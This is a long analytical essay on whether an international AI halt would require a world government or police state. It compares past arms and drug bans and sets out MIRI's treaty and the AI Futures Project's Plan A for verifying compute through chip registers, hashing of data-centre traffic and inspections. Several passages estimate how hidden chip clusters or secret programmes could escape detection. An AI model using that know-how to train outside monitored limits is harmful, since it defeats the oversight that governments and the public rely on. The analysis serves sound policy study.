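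Whether halting AI would need a global police state depends on how many people governments would have to watch. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance this research. Suppose there are 10,000 and inspectors interview each of them twice a year. An inspector who held two interviews a day for 200 days a year would complete 400, so 50 inspectors would be enough. The researchers would lose some of their freedom to publish, as nuclear scientists already have. That is a real loss, but it is much less intrusive than making everybody wear a camera around their neck.

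But interviews would miss people. Peter Barnett notes that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that a government could hide a secret programme as easily as it hides a military data centre. It would be hard to recruit many of the few leading researchers unnoticed, at least while the work needs people. If AI models could do the research themselves, tracking human researchers would achieve much less. Bostrom's story about the physics students also applies, because everyone would know from a ban that there is something to find, and over thirty years new people will learn enough to look for it.

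### From monitoring to a police state

Premise 5 combines a world authority with total surveillance, but either could exist without the other. A world authority might have power only over chip factories and large data centres, with no say over anybody's religion, newspapers or taxes. Bostrom says that his hypothesis supports only the ability to suppress what nearly everyone opposes and to settle the most dangerous international disputes. Total surveillance could also arise without a world authority if a treaty obliged each government to monitor its own citizens, and some governments would welcome the excuse to do so.

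Whether halting AI would require a global police state depends on what enforcers have to find. A body with narrow powers can police large data centres. If enforcers have to find programs on home computers, even a single-purpose body would need to see into every home, and its limited mandate would protect people much less. Matthew Barnett's conclusion about very long pauses holds only in the second case, and he admits that it also depends on hard questions about how well humanity can cooperate.

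Premise 6 is only that such an authority *might* be permanent, which is hard to deny. Thiel compares a world state to East Germany with no escape. Real East Germans could at least watch West German television and eventually leave. Matthew Barnett's milder point is that decades of communist rule still affect how eastern Germans vote. AI could also make a world state harder to overthrow by replacing officials and soldiers who might refuse orders. A halt would limit that danger if the rulers obeyed it too, though existing models can already be used to read everyone's messages.

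A global police state might be permanent, but that doesn't settle whether to risk one, because human extinction would be permanent too. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but they think the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Matthew Barnett accepts that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but in 2023 he didn't think the evidence for such a catastrophe was strong enough. So they disagree partly about how dangerous AI is, which an analysis of enforcement can't resolve.

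### Short halts and indefinite ones

For a halt of up to about three years, the countries able to build frontier AI would have to join or be kept from getting the chips, and each would need to check on the others. Some limits on research would probably be necessary too, but a police state would not be. At every rate in the table except MIRI's sixtyfold, a capability that needs 10²⁷ FLOP would still be out of reach of 16 H100s when the halt ended.

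The original argument is partly right about an indefinite halt, depending on how fast AI methods improve. If they keep improving at anything like the present rate, governments will have to choose within about a decade or two between monitoring ordinary computers and letting the halt fail. If governments can slow research a great deal, they may not face that choice for decades. Neither case implies that the world needs a single government, let alone a totalitarian one. The claim that an indefinite halt risks pervasive monitoring is much better supported than the claim that it requires a world state.

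A short halt could become indefinite, as Matthew Barnett fears. Scher and colleagues would end their proposed halt only when researchers had solved safety problems reliably for years, which might take decades. A law that expired on a fixed date unless legislators renewed it would make an indefinite halt less likely, but every developer would then know how long to wait.

All of this assumes that the halt begins before anyone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Peter Barnett points out that a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody can prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. If a developer had already published the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to find everyone running it, and even a six-month halt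 would face the problem that Matthew Barnett expects to arise after decades.

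## Did earlier international bans need a world government?

Governments have kept up several long bans without a world government. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett uses two of them to show that a pause can become permanent. The nuclear powers suspended testing in 1958 and banned tests above ground by treaty in 1963, and many countries' moratoriums on human cloning and on editing the genes of future children may never end. These cases also show that a permanent ban doesn't always need a police state, though few people strongly wanted to clone humans, so harder cases would test his argument better.

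### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring them. Nearly every country has joined. The treaty limits how many countries have the bomb much more than how many bombs they have. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, puts the world's stock at about 12,300 warheads.

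The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, compare the results with the operator's accounts, and leave seals and cameras that show whether anyone has moved the material between visits. In 2024 the IAEA made more than 3,000 such checks at over 1,300 places, an average of just over two each. Inspectors have no power over ordinary people and can't arrest anyone or search a home.

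Inspections also miss violations. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The IAEA then drew up an "additional protocol", which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in countries that accept it. In 2024, 137 countries had both this protocol and a full safeguards agreement. The agency could conclude that *all* nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

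Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* counts 31 countries that have at least explored building nuclear weapons, of which 17 started a programme and ten succeeded. South Africa later dismantled its bombs, which leaves nine nuclear-armed states. Only four of the ten got their first bomb after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Three of them, India, South Africa and Pakistan, were not members at the time. The fourth, North Korea, joined, cheated, and announced its final withdrawal in 2003.

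Countries have used force as well as inspections to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counted more than a dozen attacks between 1941 and the early 2010s on nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor under IAEA safeguards that France had supplied for civilian use. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) drew on new Iraqi sources and concluded that the raid "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". Iraq had to take a slower technical route, but ten years later it was close to being able to build a bomb. Israel's 2007 raid on a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar worked better, since Syria bulldozed the site and never rebuilt the reactor.

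The attacks on Iran show another drawback of force. They wrecked much of its nuclear programme, but outsiders also lost most of their knowledge of what was left. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran also had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs after further enrichment. Inspectors should check such material every month, but Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) reports that they hadn't been able to verify it since the June 2025 attacks. The United States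 and Israel struck Iran again in February 2026, and Iran now says that it can't discuss inspections while under threat.

During the Second World War, the Allies attacked a plant in occupied Norway that supplied Germany's nuclear programme. Nobody has attacked a great power's nuclear programme since. Fuhrmann notes that President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's in the early 1960s, and that the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, but neither went ahead. In Fuhrmann's survey, all the attacks on countries without nuclear weapons were on non-democracies. So in practice, strong countries have enforced the ban on weaker ones they distrust. This is unfair and sometimes violent, but it is far from a world government. It would also do little to enforce a halt on AI, because the countries best able to break one are the United States and China, and nobody could safely bomb either.

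The arrangement is also under strain. In 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on wording that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that wording and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

### Chemical weapons

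The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, storing and using chemical weapons. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified the destruction of all of it. The United States finished last, in 2023. The OPCW also makes a few hundred routine visits a year to chemical plants that handle ingredients that could be used in such weapons. Company staff have to let inspectors in and show them records, but the inspections don't involve the rest of the public.

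Members also have a much stronger power, the challenge inspection. Any member can demand that inspectors visit any site in another member country at short notice, and the accused country has no right to refuse. No member used this power in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because governments feared retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. It may therefore be much less intrusive in practice than on paper, but also much less useful for catching violations.

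Syria is the treaty's worst failure. Its forces killed hundreds of people with sarin, a nerve agent, near Damascus in August 2013. Syria then joined the treaty to avoid Western airstrikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The OPCW (2025) reports that inspectors have since verified that all 27 production facilities Syria declared were destroyed. But the government had kept some weapons. In 2017 it used sarin again, killing more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and it used chlorine in other attacks.

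Bashar al-Assad's dictatorship hid part of its chemical arsenal for eleven years, even with inspectors in the country. The inspectors made real progress only after his government fell in December 2024 and its successor cooperated. Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026) reports that more than 100 sites may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme, in addition to the 26 his government had declared. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

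Small groups can make chemical weapons too. In 1995 the Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released home-made sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed 13 people. The treaty was not yet in force, but even if it had been, visits to declared factories would probably not have caught the sect. Japan responded by outlawing sarin and later put the sect's successors under surveillance. It didn't start watching everyone else, and could accept that risk because another attack of that size would have been terrible but survivable.

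### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then secretly expanded its own programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of its work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but learned how big the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

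This is the most worrying precedent for a ban on AI research. The Soviet government hid an enormous amount of biological research for more than fifteen years, and AI research can likewise go on in buildings that look ordinary from outside. Scher and colleagues do at least propose interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers, which the 1975 treaty did not provide for. Pasechnik's defection suggests that whistleblowing could work, as long as secret programmes still need human staff.

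Most other countries seem to have left biological weapons alone even though nobody checked, probably because generals didn't want them much. Germs are slow, hard to aim and likely to infect the side that uses them. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, before there was a treaty, and in 2001 it rejected a plan to add inspections to the treaty, partly to protect companies' trade secrets.

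### Cloning and gene-edited children

No worldwide treaty bans human cloning. The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005, and 34 countries voted no. More than 70 countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. They enforce this through ordinary medical law, with help from funding bodies, ethics committees and journals. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and thirty years later nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person.

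In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui broke the taboo on gene editing. His team recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and altered their embryos to disable a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. Twin girls were born that year and a third child in 2019. The team had forged its ethical approval, and no authority noticed until a journalist found the trial in a public registry and he announced the births. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

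The ban failed to prevent the experiment, which needed only a small team and widely available tools, but no one has openly repeated it. A scientist who does something like this mostly gains fame, which requires telling people about it, so the disapproval of colleagues takes away the reward. A company that secretly trained a better AI model, however, could sell its work without explaining where it came from. Punishment after the fact was also enough in this case because the three edited children are no danger to anyone else.

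### Recreational drugs

Barnett's argument fits drugs best. Since 1961, UN treaties have committed nearly every country to forbidding the non-medical use of drugs such as heroin and cocaine. But the plants grow on remote hillsides, a laboratory fits in a kitchen, and neither the buyer nor the seller wants to call the police. Enforcement has therefore intruded heavily on ordinary life, with searches of cars and homes, phone taps, paid informants and long prison sentences. In 2007 American police made about 1.8 million drug arrests.

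Drug prohibition has had poor results. The UN estimates that 316 million people used a drug other than alcohol or tobacco in 2023, and that cocaine production reached a record that year. Far more people drink alcohol, so prohibition probably does keep drug use down by raising prices, but it has failed completely if the aim is to stop all drug use.

Ferguson thinks a regulator today couldn't restrain the leading AI companies any more than the FBI could restrain the Mafia in the 1950s. The comparison doesn't fit those companies very well, because they have published addresses, shareholders and data centres that use as much power as a city, whereas the drug trade can replace any dealer or laboratory within weeks. It would fit AI much better if people could train dangerous models on home computers.

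Drug prohibition supports half of Barnett's conclusion, since policing something cheap and popular does become oppressive. But national governments did the policing on their own territory, and the UN's drug control board can't arrest anyone. The record also suggests that a police state meant to stop home-made AI would have to be far more thorough than the war on drugs, and might still fail.

### Tax havens

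Barnett's own example has changed since 2023. In 2021, more than 130 governments agreed that multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country, and the rules began to take effect in 2024. Suppose a company books $1 billion of profit in a haven that taxes it at 5%. The company's home country can collect the missing 10%, or $100 million. If it doesn't, other countries where the company does business can. The low rate no longer attracts the company, and the haven forgoes $100 million it could have collected itself. Bermuda, which used to have no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% in 2025.

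The agreement removed most of the reward for staying out, so it didn't have to force Bermuda to do anything. This is a good answer to the claim that only a world government can stop countries from undercutting one another.

The United States was much harder to bring into line than the havens. President Trump rejected the deal in January 2025, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax on countries that applied it to American companies. In January 2026 the other governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main top-up rules, on the grounds that the United States has minimum taxes of its own. Barnett was therefore right that coordination is fragile. An AI halt would have the same weakness, because although Washington and Beijing could probably impose one on most other countries, no one could force them to comply.

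### What made enforcement cheap?

Earlier international bans were easy to enforce when there were few places to watch or few people wanted to cheat. It also helped if a violator who went undetected could do little harm.

| Ban | Few suppliers? | Visible facilities? | Gain from cheating | Are some failures tolerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly | Large | So far |
| Chemical weapons | No | Partly | Modest | Yes |
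| Biological weapons | No | No | Modest so far | So far |
| Cloning and gene-edited children | No | No | Small | Yes |
| Recreational drugs | No | No | Large for sellers | Yes |
| Low-tax havens | No | Yes, tax laws are public | Large for a small country | Yes |
| Frontier AI today | Yes | Mostly | Perhaps enormous | Disputed |
| Dangerous AI on home computers | No | No | Perhaps enormous | Disputed |

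Banning frontier AI today would be most like banning nuclear weapons, because a few companies make the essential equipment and large sites are hard to hide. If training became cheap enough, it would be more like banning drugs, but with much more at stake.

Even today's AI is harder to check than uranium in one respect. An inspector can measure the difference between fuel for Iran's Bushehr power station, which is enriched to 4.5%, and uranium for a bomb, which needs to be enriched to about 90%. But the same AI chip can be used to run a customer chatbot or train a forbidden model, and it looks the same while doing either.

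### If one failure is enough

All these bans failed at some point, and the world survived. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence is different because building it anywhere would endanger everyone. If they are right, a ban that works as well as the nuclear one might not be enough.

Four countries built their first nuclear weapon in the 58 years after the treaty opened for signature, an average of one every 14.5 years. If countries broke an AI halt at random at that rate, the halt would have an 81% chance of lasting three years and a 13% chance of lasting thirty. Barnett would call this too optimistic, because AI offers much larger gains than a bomb. AI could also leave less time to react. Pakistan took more than a decade to build a bomb, while Scher and colleagues concede that a country with a stock of AI chips might be able to break out of a halt quickly. But a bomb mainly threatens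 a country's enemies, and a government that thought superintelligence might kill its own citizens would have less reason to build it. Nobody knows which effect is bigger, but the estimate suggests that a halt of a few years is much more likely to last than one of several decades.

The danger of a single failure is a weaker argument for a world government than it first appears, because a world state would also need a perfect record, and even powerful states don't have one. China, for example, couldn't fully eliminate cryptocurrency mining. A world state could also break its own rules, as the Soviet government did when it ran a germ weapons programme while officially supporting the ban. Pasechnik exposed that programme by escaping to Britain, but under a world government he would have had no other country to escape to.

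War between the great powers seems a more immediate danger than a world state. Ferguson compares America's lead in AI to its monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and fears that China might take control of Taiwan's chip factories rather than wait to fall further behind. In June 2026 he proposed that the two countries use their joint dominance of AI to stop the spread of models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That limit probably comes too late, since Z.ai has already published a model with comparable skill at cyberattacks.

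## What would a verified halt or slowdown require in practice?

Ferguson's proposal would need Washington and Beijing to check on each other, and two groups have worked out in detail how they might. Scher and colleagues drafted MIRI's treaty for a halt. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for the disaster scenario *AI 2027*, published a proposal for a slowdown called Plan A. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the project's scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay it to 2040.

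### What each plan would forbid

The MIRI agreement would bar anyone from using more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, and could use only approved methods. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep running existing models, but nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to train one further.

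These limits are strict. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times the maximum compute, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were already above the limit in mid-2025. They set it low because nobody can tell before training a model what it will be able to do, and because the same amount of compute produces a better model every year.

Governments would also have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it under monitoring at a declared site. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips to a bigger centre and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

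A government that found a violation would normally start with sanctions, such as trade restrictions or visa bans. As a last resort, it could sabotage the offender's computers, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

Plan A also starts with chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that factories would be allowed to sell AI chips only to licensed customers, who would install them in registered data centres. The United States and China would each send auditors to the other's sites. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek could keep training stronger models, up to a capability ceiling that both governments would raise at the same time.

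In the mid-2030s the companies would pause when their models were about as capable as the best human experts, and use those models to work out how to make superintelligence safe. According to an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), the pause could continue indefinitely if nobody solved that problem.

Each power would also have a way to stop the other's compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes an arrangement in which the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular coded messages from the other country to keep working. Plan A calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". The coded messages resemble Buterin's proposal for chips that need a weekly authorisation, except that Buterin wanted to make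 it impossible to shut down one country alone.

| | MIRI agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt until researchers can make superintelligence safe, perhaps for decades | Slow down, with superintelligence in about 2040 |
| Main limit | Size of each training run | Capability of the models |
| New chips | The treaty's council can cap production | Production keeps growing, but only for audited sites |
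| Research | Ban work that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train | Publish it, but forbid the use of dangerous methods |
| Last resort | Sabotage, seizure or military strikes | Each power disables or destroys the other's compute |

### Why 16 chips?

The limit of 16 H100s follows from the limits on training. Each H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen running at 40% of peak perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵. At that rate, the owner of an unmonitored group of chips could do 10²² FLOP of training, the amount that normally requires approval, in about 18 days. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount that the treaty bans, would take about five years.

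Scher and colleagues get shorter times of 7.3 days and two years. They assume that the chips use less precise arithmetic, which doubles their speed, and run at 50% of their peak. Two years is probably still too slow to be useful, but it leaves a much smaller margin than five years does.

The same calculation, again at 40% use, shows what larger groups could do. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how hard they would be to find.

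| H100-equivalents | Time for 10²² FLOP | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Difficulty of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Hard |
| 100 | 3 days | 9–10 months | Possibly quite hard |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 1 month | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Easy |

The 1,000-chip row is the worrying one because a group that size could finish a banned training run in a month and might escape notice. The treaty's timetable also looks too optimistic. Its text allows 120 days to register every group above the limit, but according to an appendix, the search for the smallest ones is expected to last into a second year.

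Neither plan relies on monitoring ordinary computers. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. That share will shrink as training requires less computing power.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors would begin with the chip factories, because few companies can make advanced chips. Factory records show how many chips each plant made, and sales records show who bought them. Electricity use provides a separate check. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site that large needs a substation and large power lines, which satellites can photograph.

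Inspectors would then visit the sites and compare the chips with the owner's list. Under the MIRI agreement, each government would update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction.

Much of this is possible already. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations Scientific Advisory Board, lists several things inspectors could check now or soon, including how much compute a country has, roughly where that compute is, and how much of it goes to training rather than inference.

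### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing, which they can't tell by looking. The most developed idea is for operators to declare their work and for inspectors to recheck a random sample of it.

1. The operator declares which models and programs its machines are running.
2. Devices on the cables in and out of the data centre compute a hash of everything that passes. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, proposed putting them on every such cable.
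3. The operator keeps the data, and the inspectors get only the hashes.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some records at random. The operator loads them into a sealed facility with no outside connection.
5. Computers there check the records against the hashes, repeat the declared work and report whether the results match.

The operator can't rewrite a record after learning that inspectors have chosen it, because the new version would have a different hash. If a fraction f of the records is false and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance that they find nothing wrong is (1 − f)ⁿ. If one record in 1,000 is false, inspectors who check 1,000 records will miss the problem 37% of the time, and those who check 5,000 will miss it less than 1% of the time. These odds hold even if the data centre produces billions of records, so the work stays manageable.

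Repeating a computation can verify it only if the same inputs always give exactly the same output, which AI software doesn't normally guarantee. Some developers already use versions that do guarantee this, and one developer reports that they run about 5% slower.

Another safeguard would be to slow the connections between machines in a data centre. With present methods, chips must exchange much more data during training than when they answer requests, so a data centre with slow connections could serve customers but would be very bad at training a large model. The AI Futures Project wants engineers to develop kits for slowing the connections in existing data centres. The MIRI agreement would also ban research on training methods that work outside monitored sites.

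### What would inspectors learn?

With the hashing system, inspectors would know where the chips were, how much data went in and out, and whether the samples matched. They wouldn't see customers' messages or a model's weights. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that the sealed facility would release only an answer in a format both sides had agreed beforehand. But the operator would have to keep the full records for as long as anyone might ask to check them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* notes that these records could identify every pass of data through a model, so they would be dangerous if the wrong people obtained them.

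Developers who trained medium-sized models would have much less privacy under the MIRI agreement. They would have to hand over all their code, give inspectors supervised access to all their data, and provide copies of the model on request. Inspectors couldn't take data off-site, but the treaty's technical body would pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments. A French company that trained such a model would probably reveal its methods to both governments, and France would have no equivalent right to see theirs.

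### What is ready in 2026?

Governments could begin counting chips and inspecting data centres as soon as they signed an agreement. They could also switch off any chips whose use they couldn't check. Automatically rechecking the chips' work, however, is still experimental. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes building a pilot system for a single rack of Nvidia H200s. A frontier data centre has thousands of racks, and its owner might be trying to cheat.

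Alexander says the technology that Plan A needs would take one or two years to get ready, but Scher and colleagues expect controls built into the chips themselves to take two to five. Until then, they would station inspectors in the data centres full-time, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two in every commercial nuclear plant.

Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually protect privacy better. These are mathematical proofs that a computer ran an approved program correctly, and they don't reveal the data or the weights. In one small experiment, producing a proof took over a million times as long as the computation it checked, so for now an operator could prove only a tiny random sample of its computations.

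Money is not the main obstacle to a verified halt or slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox report an initial cost of a few billion dollars for hardware, plus 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. By comparison, companies spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI.

Checking how armies use AI would be far harder than checking data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, identifies workable ways to verify some international agreements but concludes that detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons would probably face severe political difficulties. So an agreement could stop a country from training a better model but do little about the drones that run its existing models.

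Existing models are a growing problem for the MIRI agreement too. When Scher and colleagues wrote it, they thought models already in use couldn't do much to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That is harder to believe now that Anthropic makes itself wait 14 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If running a model can speed up forbidden research, inspectors have to understand what it is being used for, which is more intrusive than checking that nobody is training a new one.

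### Banning research or publishing it

The MIRI agreement would make it illegal to fund, teach or publish research that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also ban work on better AI chips. Researchers could still develop AI for particular jobs, such as diagnosing disease. Without these bans, better methods would eventually make a limit of 16 chips useless. Scher and colleagues point out that since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it.

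Plan A would require AI companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their models. Governments could forbid a dangerous method, but everybody would know about it. Kokotajlo thinks openness would help safety researchers, let the public see what values a company was putting into its AI, and allow other companies and countries to catch up. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* makes the safety argument that people could learn which developments were frightening and stop pursuing them.

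The plan's treatment of chips makes this less reckless than it sounds. A secret project could read the published research, but it couldn't get more chips that way. The plan would let the lawful stock of compute grow while slowing the improvement of methods, in the hope of keeping lawful projects far ahead of secret ones.

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that somebody might publish a method so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware. The reader wanted to limit such knowledge to researchers with security clearance, and to place Chinese officials in American laboratories and vice versa. Another participant replied that both governments would then know the dangerous method, and each could use it without the other finding out. One of the plan's authors was willing to consider stricter limits, but worried that they would make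 it harder for the public to judge the risks.

Who is right depends mostly on whether the next big advance needs a lot of compute. The Chicago review and the comparison of older training methods suggest that most big advances do, which favours publication. If a few people with ordinary computers could make such an advance, publishing it might be disastrous, but a ban on their research would be very hard to enforce. The length of the agreement also matters, because some progress in methods would be tolerable under a plan to finish by 2040 but not during a halt of several decades.

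### Who would be in charge?

An Executive Council would govern the MIRI agreement. Its first two members would be the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. The council would appoint the head of a technical body that ran the inspections. In an emergency, the head could tighten the limits on training at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries could suggest amendments and might take part in some debates, but they would have no vote unless the council admitted them as members.

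The council would not be a world state, because it couldn't impose anything on the United States or China against their will, and it would depend on national governments for its money, much of its intelligence and any use of force. For every other country, though, it would come uncomfortably close to one on this single subject. A country that stayed out couldn't buy AI chips from members and might face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. A member could leave only by giving a year's notice and then surrendering or disabling all its larger groups of chips. India, for example, would have to accept rules on AI that two foreign powers had written and could change without its consent.

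Plan A has no global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others could see whether it was doing so. The agreement would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Alexander describes countries other than the two big powers as something between observers and voters. They would get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules.

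The last stage of Plan A is harder to reconcile with national independence. Around 2040, if people had become very confident that AI systems were safe, governments would give those systems the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons. Elected leaders would still make ordinary policy. Even if each country had its own system, an AI that could overrule a president about war would have more of the powers of a world state than any inspector would. But auditing chips does not require that step, and a government could accept the slowdown while refusing to give AI systems this authority.

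### The authors' own estimates of failure

Scher and colleagues do not estimate how likely their treaty is to work, but the AI Futures Project gives sobering odds for Plan A.

The AI Futures Project thinks governments could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. Its members had different intuitions about how large a secret project might be, according to *Plan A*'s list of problems that still need work. Their best guess, quoted in a reader's comment there, is that a Chinese programme begun a year before the deal could get 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of it. The middle estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, though that figure doesn't account for the chance that somebody would discover the programme later.

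That is a tiny share of the compute the project expects to exist by then, but it is nearly as much as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that the MIRI agreement would allow, in about half an hour. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. At the end of 2025, 1.5% of the world's compute was probably about 200,000 H100-equivalents. The same percentage becomes more dangerous with each year of delay because the total grows, which is a good reason to start counting chips before there is an agreement on what to do with them.

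The AI Futures Project estimates only about a 10% chance that a secret project would build AI better than top human experts without anyone noticing before 2040. It expects such a project to have about a thirtieth of the compute the leading laboratories had before the deal, and to struggle to use lawful models for its research undetected.

The project is much more worried about politics. It estimates a 50% chance that the agreement will collapse or weaken significantly before 2040. If the deal began in 2029, the risk would be about 6% a year, close to the rate at which new countries have acquired nuclear weapons since 1968. Alexander mentions the Iran nuclear agreement, which lasted barely two years before the United States left, and the US-Russian arms treaties, which held for decades but expired in 2026.

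A collapse of Plan A could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried it. Forethought calculates that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. After a collapse, that extra compute could speed up an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Forethought assumes that every tenfold increase in compute makes this process five times as fast. On that assumption, an explosion that would have taken a year before this growth would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Forethought would rather limit the growth of compute first and let methods improve slowly. The MIRI agreement's cap on chip production would reduce the same danger, but it would also give up much of the economic growth that is supposed to make Plan A attractive.

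Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan's authors see only a 5–20% chance of anything like it happening. Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the plan were carried out, but he supports it because he considers the alternatives worse. Someone who thinks AI is much less dangerous than he does could accept these estimates and still reasonably reject the plan.

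### What Washington and Beijing would have to accept

A critical essay, also called *AI 2040*, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators don't. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain, make threats and yell at each other until they agree to ban it. The critic thinks no country would make its economy so vulnerable to a rival without knowing how the two would resolve such disputes. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still be better than the present situation and invited the critic to suggest something better.

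Under the MIRI agreement, an accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council can then order an inspection, and the government must let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. A veto would look very suspicious, and the other country could still rely on its spies and satellites. But because both plans avoid a world state, neither gives anyone the power to settle a dispute between the two strongest members.

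Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat Plan A depends on. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed its data centres, the Americans would destroy China's. By then the factories and robots that supplied most of both economies would be targets too. A Chinese leader might decide to join the race instead. The critical essay adds that early-warning radar can detect nuclear missiles, whereas evidence of cheating on AI might come from a panel of experts who disagreed. Forethought suggests letting AI systems bomb data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies before anyone could check it.

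The gains would also be unequal. By Forethought's reading of the plan, the United States would have about ten times as much compute as China before the deal and less than twice as much in 2040. China would also get the published American research. If the deal then collapsed and neither side destroyed the other's compute, China would be in a much stronger position than it is now, which an American president would find hard to defend.

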